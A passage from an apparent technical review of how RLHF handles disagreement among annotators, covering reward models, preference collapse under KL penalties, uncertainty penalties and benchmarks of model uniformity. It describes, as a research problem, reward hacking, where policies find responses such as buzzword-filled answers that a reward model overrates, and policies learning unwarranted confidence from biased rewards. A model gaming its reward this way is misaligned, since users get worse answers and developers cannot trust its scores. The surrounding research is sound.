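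This uses less than a tenth of the data in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, methods that train a policy directly on the votes without a reward model cannot avoid this waste. Fitting one reward model per type and averaging their scores would use every vote, but would require more training and storage.

Researchers tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model's agreement with the true average ranking rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and a policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers drew simulated votes for each pair until all three types of user agreed, so they never had to discard a pair. A developer using human annotators would have to pay for the votes that disagree.

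### Groups, juries and individual users

If the developer knows more about annotators, each reward function can represent particular people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) fits one reward function to each group of annotators, and developers can define the groups by demographic traits or similar voting patterns. The policy then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off. Halpern and colleagues say the method showed that this can stop the majority from overshadowing minority views, but note that it relies on groups with stable, coherent preferences.

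*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) models individual annotators instead. The method needs a dataset that links each label to the annotator who gave it and to that person's traits, such as gender, race or politics. A network learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

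Gordon and colleagues applied this to toxic comments, not to reward models. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to specify juries, and the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. The proportion of non-white members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

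Part of that improvement may come from learning who is strict and who is lenient. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that adding just one fixed correction per annotator makes a toxicity model much more accurate for individuals. Such corrections wouldn't help a reward model predict comparisons, because they would shift an annotator's scores for both responses equally.

A user who was not an annotator has no reward function of their own. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) addresses this with an encoder, a network that compresses a user's earlier comparisons into a short list of numbers. The reward model takes these numbers as an extra input, which serves as inferred hidden context, so it can give different users different scores for the same response.

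### Predicting what one person wants

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models predict individual preferences. It used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response that did what the list asked for and another that avoided doing so. A reward model is correct if it ranks the first response higher.

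| Model and input | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, question and responses only | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, with the user's list | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, 3B, no user summary | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, 3B, with user summary | 68.0% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| Variational preference learning, 8B, no user summary | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
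| Variational preference learning, 8B, with user summary | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |

The 75.9% was the highest score for any model without the user's list. That model received no information about the user, so its score measures how often an individual's wishes match general taste. Some of the score may also reflect general quality, since human raters gave the preferred responses between 4.89 and 4.99 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.72.

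Ma and colleagues found that adding a user's past posts to the input of standard reward models lowered their accuracy. They then trained a separate model to predict a list of the user's wishes from the posts, which restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Among the models they fine-tuned themselves, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model without a user summary did best in all three subjects, ahead of every personalised method.

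This was a hard test for variational preference learning. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues replaced the user's earlier comparisons with a written profile. The results show that a profile is a poor substitute for the user's own list, but they don't show how the method performs with the data it was designed for.

Each question belongs to one user, so the benchmark also can't show whether a model would reverse its preference for a user who wanted the opposite. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a more direct check. It scores a user's held-out comparisons with the reward function fitted to that user, then with one fitted to another user chosen at random. If accuracy doesn't fall, the first function contains nothing specific to that user.

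### Privacy, sparse data and stereotypes

These methods need different amounts of personal information. Shirali and colleagues' correction needs only a code showing that two votes came from the same person. Jury learning needs traits that many people consider private, and personalisation needs a record of what each user has asked or preferred. Removing names gives limited protection, because a person's votes on abortion, religion and gender identity can reveal their politics and faith.

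Splitting preference data by person or group also leaves little for each reward model. Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators made about 65 comparisons each. If they were spread evenly over the dataset's five countries, two genders, four age bands and three levels of education, each combination would have about 30 people and 2,000 comparisons. The Skywork reward models were trained on around 26 million. One person's 65 comparisons can adjust a shared model but can't train one from scratch.

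A reward function for a broader group has more training data but hides more disagreement. If 70% of religious users and 50% of other users preferred the safer care-home advice, a reward function for religious users would favour it, and a policy trained on that function would give the other 30% of religious users advice they did not prefer. The Community Alignment survey suggests that this problem would be severe if users were grouped by nationality, which explained little of the variation in people's choices.

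Jury learning models each annotator separately, so it doesn't treat a group as having one opinion. But a developer who fills jury seats by race or gender still assumes that those traits determine whose views are missing. Halpern and colleagues don't use traits at all. They keep their set of reward functions small partly because they worry that a model tailored to each user would create echo chambers.

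### When one answer must serve everyone

A public-information chatbot may have to give everyone the same answer, so the developer has to combine their reward functions. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of people's rewards gives a ranking that depends on their preferences alone. This is because votes don't fix the zero point of anyone's rewards.

Suppose one group scores response A at 2 and B at 1, while another scores A at 0 and B at 3. A policy that maximises the lowest score picks B, because B's lowest score is 1 and A's is 0. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores doesn't change which response that group prefers, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so the policy picks A. The average favours B in both cases. *MaxMin-RLHF* therefore needs a rule for setting each group's zero point, and that rule can determine which response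 is picked.

Pairwise calibration doesn't provide enough information to compare answers by their average reward. In the financial-aid example, a set of five functions matches the votes perfectly if four give a higher score to the answer without the grant and one gives a higher score to the answer that mentions it. The developer could use the fifth function to train a policy for low-income students, which a single score would not allow. But like a single score, the set doesn't show how much the grant is worth to those students, so the developer still can't tell which answer is better on average. Shirali and colleagues can average rewards only because they assume that people choose more consistently when they care more.

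## What does training a policy do to the disagreement that remains?

Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated. Sixty per cent of people prefer response A, which respects the mother's wish to stay at home, and the reward margin is the correct 0.405. With a common training setting, the policy will still write A about 98% of the time, because RLHF trains it to earn a high average reward, which it can do without reproducing the split.

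### From a 60–40 split to a 98% policy

A policy earns the highest average reward by always writing the top-scoring response, even if only 51% of people prefer it. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular way to restrain the policy in RLHF as of 2026. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

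where $\pi$ gives the policy's probability of writing each response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probability under a reference model, usually the policy as it was before RLHF, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The KL term is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the policy writes. It is zero when the policy and the reference are identical.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. This means that $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every response, which gives the solution

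$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which includes a short proof, describes the result as the original policy tilted exponentially by the reward. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B and the reward model is calibrated to their votes, the policy's odds of writing A are

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

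A 60–40 split in favor of A gives odds of 1.5. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58, so the policy writes A 98.3% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds stay at 1.5 and the policy writes A 60% of the time.

| Share of people who prefer A | Policy writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
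| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. This range is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, which some developers change before training. The formula also describes the end point of training, but developers often stop earlier.

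Some training algorithms remove the size of the margin. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call this family of methods the mainstream approach. Suppose a group contains two copies of A and two of B. The rescaled scores are 1 for A and −1 for B whether the margin is 0.405 or 4. In a real group, differences in writing quality would make the match less exact, but the update no longer depends directly on whether 60% or 98% of people prefer A.

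### The pull of the reference model

Raising $\beta$ to 1 stops the policy from exaggerating the majority, but it also gives the reference model more influence. Suppose 60% of people prefer B, and the reference model favours A by 99 to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy's odds of writing A are 99 × 0.4/0.6, or 66 to 1, so it writes A 98.5% of the time even though most people prefer B.

Researchers disagree about what causes the one-sidedness. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty merely opposes that pressure. The second account is right about where the pressure comes from, since a policy without any penalty would write only the top-scoring response. But Slocum and colleagues identify why the penalty is a poor remedy. It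 combines two terms:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,H(\pi)$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the cross-entropy, is high when the policy produces responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. A developer who wants more variety has to raise $\beta$, which also pulls the policy towards the responses that the reference model tends to produce.

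The penalty for dropping a response is also small. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, a policy that never writes B has a KL of 0.69, so its penalty is 0.07 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Its average reward is 0.20 higher than the reference model's, which more than offsets the penalty. A policy that always wrote something with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference would have a penalty of 1.38. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this asymmetry in training for reasoning, where models under a standard penalty narrowed to a few "shortcut" solutions and dropped other valid ones.

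### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for a policy that almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Their main case is a reference model that already gives one response almost all the probability, as in the 99-to-1 example. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) use the term for the simpler case without a KL penalty, where the policy always writes the top-scoring response.

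Xiao and colleagues looked for a replacement penalty that would make the policy's probabilities match the shares predicted by the reward model. They wrote down the conditions that the best policy must satisfy, which led to a differential equation for the extra term. Its only solution is $-\ln \pi(y)$, apart from additions that don't affect which policy is best. The average of $-\ln \pi(y)$ is the entropy, so the policy should maximise

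$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + H(\pi)$$

The solution is $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$. With a margin of 0.405, the policy writes A 60% of the time whatever the reference model favoured. The theorem assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL penalty with other common measures of distance from the reference doesn't remove the bias, because the reference model's probabilities are still a factor in the solution.

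To test whether reference models are lopsided in practice, they had Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B write two responses to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the cause. A language model writes text in word fragments called tokens, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one in five, a response with ten extra tokens is about ten million times less likely.

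The result is therefore weak evidence that reference models suppress opinions. A model could give half its probability to texts advising independence and half to texts advising a care home, yet any two texts would still differ enormously in probability. The total probability of each kind of advice is what matters to a user.

The same problem affects the proposed solution. The theorem matches shares over individual texts, so a position with more possible wordings gets more probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer any text advising independence to any text advising a care home, but the care-home advice can be worded in three times as many ways. The matching policy would then recommend independence only a third of the time. The reference model is biased, but its probabilities do reflect how the wordings of each position add up.

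### Testing the matching regulariser

The plain version of the method also produced bad text. After training with it, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 with an ordinary KL penalty. A perplexity of 2,344 means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2,344 equally likely tokens. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are roughly 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over these texts, which the reward model has never learned to score reliably.

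Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses that are likely enough under the reference model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. They trained both language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For pairs of generated responses, they measured how far the policy's relative probabilities were from the reward model's predictions. For each setting, the table gives the best result among the three thresholds they tried.

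| Model | β | Mismatch, KL penalty | Mismatch, matching method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |

The range of 29% to 41% in the paper's abstract combines the Llama result at a $\beta$ of 1 with the OPT result at 0.1. The rows with a $\beta$ of 1 are the fairer test because, at 0.1, the researchers multiplied the reward model's scores by ten and treated the result as the preference to match. A policy that matched it would still exaggerate a 60–40 split.

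Even there, the policies were far from matching. If people split evenly on every pair and a policy always gave all the probability to one response, the mismatch would be 0.69. Llama's mismatch was still 1.57 after the improvement. Its responses had also grown from an average of 108 tokens to 254, and the entropy measure had fallen from 1.05 to 0.79. If most responses were similar in length, their probabilities would differ less, which could lower the mismatch without making the policy more likely to express a minority view. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the output with people's votes.

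### Separate weights for variety and caution

Slocum and colleagues say that Xiao and colleagues did no experiments "in a generative setting". That is too strong, since they fine-tuned two models and measured the text they produced, but they didn't check whether the answers covered more viewpoints. Slocum and colleagues did, using a method called Soft Preference Learning. It keeps the reference model but gives entropy a weight of its own, $\alpha$:

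$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1 comes close to matching, with only a mild influence from the reference. In the 99-to-1 example, where 60% of people prefer B, the policy would then write A 51% of the time instead of 98.5%.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B models with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model and in theory has the same solution as RLHF. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini rated groups of four responses on how much they differed in content and how much they contradicted each other. The researchers compared their method with raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to get varied text, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens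 more often. Their method gave more variety for the same quality on all nine combinations of measures, while raising the temperature produced nonsense much sooner.

But quality also fell as $\alpha$ approached the value that matches the population. The best results came from settings between ordinary training and full matching. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels are one reason, citing evidence that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF, their training dataset, is random error. If so, a policy that exaggerates the majority filters out careless votes, much as a majority label does, but a single setting of $\alpha$ treats careless and sincere votes alike.

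Their models' confidence was also better calibrated, but they measured this on multiple-choice questions with correct answers. They didn't test whether the policy expressed opinions in the same proportions as any population does.

### Is matching the population the right target?

Matching makes sense when the output will be used in bulk. A researcher who samples a thousand answers to simulate a survey wants 400 of them to favour the care home. Slocum and colleagues argue that matching also matters for a chatbot with millions of users, because a policy that always gives the majority's answer may reinforce dominant views. In their example, opinion on how to reduce income inequality splits 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% among four options. With scores that match those shares, a reference model that gives each option equal probability and a $\beta$ of 0.1, RLHF would choose the most popular option more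 than 99.99% of the time.

For one person asking one question, matching is harder to defend. If users' preferences split 60–40 and the policy always writes A, 60% of users get the answer they prefer. If the policy instead writes A at random 60% of the time, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, do. The person asking about her mother would get one of two opposite recommendations by chance, and might get the other if she asked again. In the financial-aid example, a matching policy would mention the Pell Grant in one answer in five, so four in five low-income students would still not hear of it.

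Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion. They illustrate its value with a restaurant chain whose choice between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish might depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. A manager who asked a chatbot once would not learn the split, even if the chatbot recommended the vegan dish nine times in ten. The manager needs an answer that states the proportions, and the policy will reliably write one only if the reward model scores it above both one-sided recommendations.

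### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers also adjust rewards during training to limit reward hacking, in which a policy trained to score highly finds responses that the reward model overrates. Uncertainty penalties do this by lowering the reward wherever the reward model's score is doubtful.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request for a "brief and practical tip". A concise, useful answer scored 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scored 20. The four responses in the group averaged 9, so GRPO pushed the policy slightly away from the good answer and strongly towards the bad one. Their method, published in June 2026, trains the reward model to output quantiles, then adjusts the resulting interval on held-out data so that it contains the true reward about as often as intended. Responses with wide intervals then count less in training. The researchers report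 less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three preference datasets.

Most earlier penalties combined the scores of an ensemble, by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays a KL cost for departing from what the reward model believes. The reward that survives this is

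$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A large $\beta$ heavily penalizes the adversary for changing the distribution, so the result stays close to the mean. The result is close to the lowest score when $\beta$ is near zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result falls below the mean by the variance divided by $2\beta$.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. If the eight give it 3 and the two give it −1, the mean is 2.2.

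| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the bell-curve version falls far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues note this flaw but still recommend that version as a default, because small ensembles can't estimate the finer details of a distribution. They use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty only for simplicity, so a developer can choose a gentler setting.

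Their derivation also has an optimistic version, in which uncertainty raises the reward by as much as it lowers it in the bell-curve case. Choosing the pessimistic version to guard against reward hacking is reasonable when the spread comes from a lack of data, and Hahami and colleagues say the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks this kind of uncertainty.

### When the penalty falls on disagreement

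A developer who subtracts the spread of a distributional reward model's scores from their mean may penalise responses for being controversial. Suppose half of people score an answer 5 and the other half score it 1, while everyone scores a blander answer 2.8. The first answer has the higher mean, but subtracting the standard deviation lowers its score from 3 to 1, so the blander answer ranks higher.

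| Rule | Divisive answer | Bland answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.8 | Divisive |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.8 | Bland |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 2.8 | Bland |

The divisive answer has a standard deviation of 2, so even the mild rule in the second row lowers its score by a full point. Policy training then magnifies the change. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy would give the divisive answer 88% of the time without the penalty and 0.03% of the time with it.

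People who would have scored the divisive answer 5 lose 2.2 points, and those who would have scored it 1 gain 1.8. A developer might prefer that outcome, as with the low-quantile scoring that made harmful answers less attractive. But it is a choice about how to treat people who disagree, and a developer trying to prevent reward hacking could make it without noticing. Collecting more votes wouldn't remove the penalty, because people would still disagree.

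*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies such a penalty deliberately. The method reduces a reward's weight when an ensemble's value estimates differ or when annotators' scores differ, on the assumption that the reward is more likely to be wrong in both cases. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in grid-based games and simulated robot control. The annotators were synthetic, so their differences didn't come from conflicting values, and the experiments didn't involve language models.

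The assumption is sensible if annotators differ because they can't tell whether a robot has cleaned a room or hidden the rubbish. It fails on the care-home question, where the people who chose B know what they want. Pan and colleagues' method could have a similar effect, though they present interval width as a sign of the reward model's uncertainty. Their strongest guarantee assumes that the distribution of rewards for a response has a single peak, which would be false if people either loved or hated the response.

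### Rewards for sounding sure

A policy can also learn to sound certain because the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with RewardBench's pairs of better and worse responses. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random score to each response, between 7 and 10 for high confidence or between 0 and 3 for low. In one test, they compared copies of the same response that differed only in this score.

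The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the response was the worse of its original pair. When the researchers gave the better response a low confidence score and the worse response a high one, the models ranked the worse response higher much more often than before. The test included a conventional reward model and a DPO-trained language model used as a reward model.

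Policies showed the same tendency. On one set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, two language models gave a range of confidence ratings before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards. This comparison alone doesn't prove that the reward model was responsible, but Leng and colleagues also changed the rewards and retrained the policies. One remedy, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model to give higher scores for high confidence in better responses and for low confidence in worse ones.

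The other remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence before scoring the response, compares the score with a running average, and adjusts it:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is the running average and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an answer gains 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below.

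Both remedies improved calibration across six datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PPO-M reduced Llama3-8B's expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. This error compares stated confidence with how often answers are correct, so these results don't show how the policies would word an opinion. An appended number is also an unusual way to express confidence, and a reward model might respond differently to phrases such as "definitely" or "it depends".

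A policy can also become overconfident without a learned reward model. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studies training on automatically checked answers. It proves that, without regularisation, a policy can get the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct solution, and argues that this makes the policy overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Correcting a reward model's bias towards confident wording, the mechanism Leng and colleagues found, would not affect this one.

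Their remedies could make a policy more confident on contested questions. PPO-M assumes that the response annotators chose deserves high confidence. If the majority label on the care-home pair is "A wins", the reward model learns to give higher scores to confident recommendations of A and hesitant recommendations of B. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score, but this would not reliably exclude contested pairs, because reward models often give large margins to pairs that divide people.

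## Do deployed models treat contested questions as settled?

Deployed models often treat contested questions as settled when a test makes them pick a verdict. Most give the same answer nearly every time when asked whether someone behaved acceptably, even on dilemmas that split people evenly. When they write freely about politics, they mostly treat opposing requests alike but leave out views that many people hold. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot through supervised examples, RLHF and other methods, makes answers much more uniform. It is harder to show how much of this uniformity comes from the reward model.

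### Four behaviours that look alike

Suppose the user from the care-home example asks a chatbot what to do about her mother. The chatbot could treat the question as settled in several ways, and each needs its own test.

| Behaviour | In the care-home example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | The answer recommends respecting the mother's wish | Read single answers and record whether they take a side |
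| The same verdict every time | A hundred fresh conversations all end in that recommendation | Ask repeatedly and compare the answers with how people split |
| Missing views | The answer never gives the case for moving | Ask people who hold each view whether the answer represents it |
| Unwarranted confidence | The answer calls the choice obvious, although 40% of people disagree | Compare the model's confidence with how people split |

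A model can do one of these without the others. If it recommended staying at home in 60 of 100 conversations and moving in the other 40, its recommendations would match the split in public opinion, but every user would get a one-sided answer. If it set out both cases fairly every time, its answers would be uniform, but they would include both views.

### Verdicts on moral dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give the same verdict every time. They took posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o-mini reworded the posts, and the researchers kept only the 7% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each. Ten models, most released in 2024, then judged each dilemma as many times as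 people had, choosing "acceptable" or "unacceptable" each time.

For each dilemma, the researchers compared how often people and the model judged the behaviour acceptable. The average gap was between 23 and 34 percentage points, depending on the model. On the most divisive dilemmas, where only 50% to 60% of people agreed, the GPT models differed from people by about 34 points. If people split evenly, a 34-point gap means the model gave one verdict about 84% of the time. With 32 answers from people and 32 from the model, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points.

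Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgements only when people largely agree. Much of this pattern would appear even if a model always gave the majority's verdict. Such a model would differ from the human split by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. The dilemmas are spread evenly between those extremes, so its average gap would be about 25 points, close to the GPT models' result. The experiment is good evidence that models commit to one verdict, but not that their judgement gets worse on divisive dilemmas.

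The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values, such as honesty and justice. The ten most common values made up 82% of all mentions in the models' explanations but 35% in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference may come from the set-up, because the models answered one prompt that asked for a concise explanation, while the human reasons came from dozens of commenters with different habits.

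Commenters on the forum could say that nobody was in the wrong, that everybody was, or that they needed more information, but those replies made up only 1.4% of judgements. This makes the forced choice seem a less serious flaw, even though a model might otherwise have answered "it depends". The commenters may be unusually ready to take sides, though, because they chose to join a forum devoted to verdicts.

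When Russo and colleagues told the models in the prompt which values to weigh, drawing them at random from those that people cite on similar topics, the average gap fell to 8 points. On the most divisive dilemmas it fell from 31 points to 5. With 32 answers per dilemma, chance alone would normally produce a gap of more than 5 points, so that figure is doubtful unless those dilemmas had many more judgements than average. Still, the models could clearly reach and defend the less common verdict when prompted towards it.

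### Do different models give the same answers?

Asking a second chatbot helps a user who distrusts the first only if the second might answer differently. *Artificial Hivemind* compared 25 models by sending each the same 100 open-ended requests and collecting 50 responses per request. The researchers represented each response's meaning as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

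Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a proper comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them with pairs of responses to unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, which would show whether models are more alike than people are. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its reference pairs are not a matched baseline.

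Both studies examined requests for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The rest contained dozens of other comparisons, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

The moral dilemmas are more relevant to contested questions than the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 58% of the requests ask for creative writing. Russo and colleagues combined the verdicts of all their models into one panel. The average gap between the panel's verdicts and people's was 22 points, compared with 29 for the models individually, so the models disagreed with one another to some extent. But on the most divisive dilemmas the panel was still about 30 points off, which means that if people split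 evenly, about 80% of the panel's verdicts favored the same side.

### Which views do answers leave out?

A response has "Overton pluralism" if it represents every view in the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this with 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population and 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other value-laden subjects. Each participant wrote their own view on three questions, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements other participants had written.

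The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. On gun control, for example, they found six groups. The largest, about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws, while a group of about 5% wanted some regulation but also affirmed the right to own guns. A response covers a group's view if the group rates it at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The score is the share of views covered, either counting every view equally or weighting each by the number of people who hold it.

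| Response | Views counted equally | Views weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Imaginary response that covers one view only | 0.17 | – |
| Imaginary response that covers the largest view only | – | 0.52 |
| All eight models' responses combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

By this measure, a typical answer covered a little more than twice as many views as an answer that satisfied a single group. Yet only DeepSeek V3 beat a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. All eight answers together left almost a third of the views uncovered. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, all released by spring 2025.

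The answers may have included those views despite the low scores. An answer that gave one fair paragraph to each of six positions might earn a 3 from everybody, because most of the text would be about other people's opinions. It would then score zero, while an answer that argued for one position would score at least one in six. Results for small groups are also noisy, because each question had about 60 participants, so the result for a view held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings.

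*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that any coverage score depends on who proposed the list of views and who judged them defensible. It recommends checking automated judges against human judgments, especially on views unfamiliar to the automated judge.

Coverage also depends on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on the 15 political questions but the worst on the other 45 when views were weighted by size. A model may also mention the right topics without expressing the views people hold about them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared model-written book reviews with human ones and found that models covered the topics people discussed much better than the perspectives people expressed. In the care-home case, an answer could mention the risk of falls without giving the argument that a daughter ought to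 insist.

### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

Developers' own tests give more favourable results, partly because they measure something else. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as asking for a case for the Democrats' health policy and a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on whether they were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether the tested model refused.

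| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The high scores in the middle column show that most of these models will argue either side when asked, but not what they recommend to someone who asks without taking a side. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against moving an elderly parent and still advise every undecided user to respect the parent's wish.

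The lower figures on opposing views are also hard to interpret as overconfidence, because many prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a joke. A user who wants a persuasive essay may not want it to concede points.

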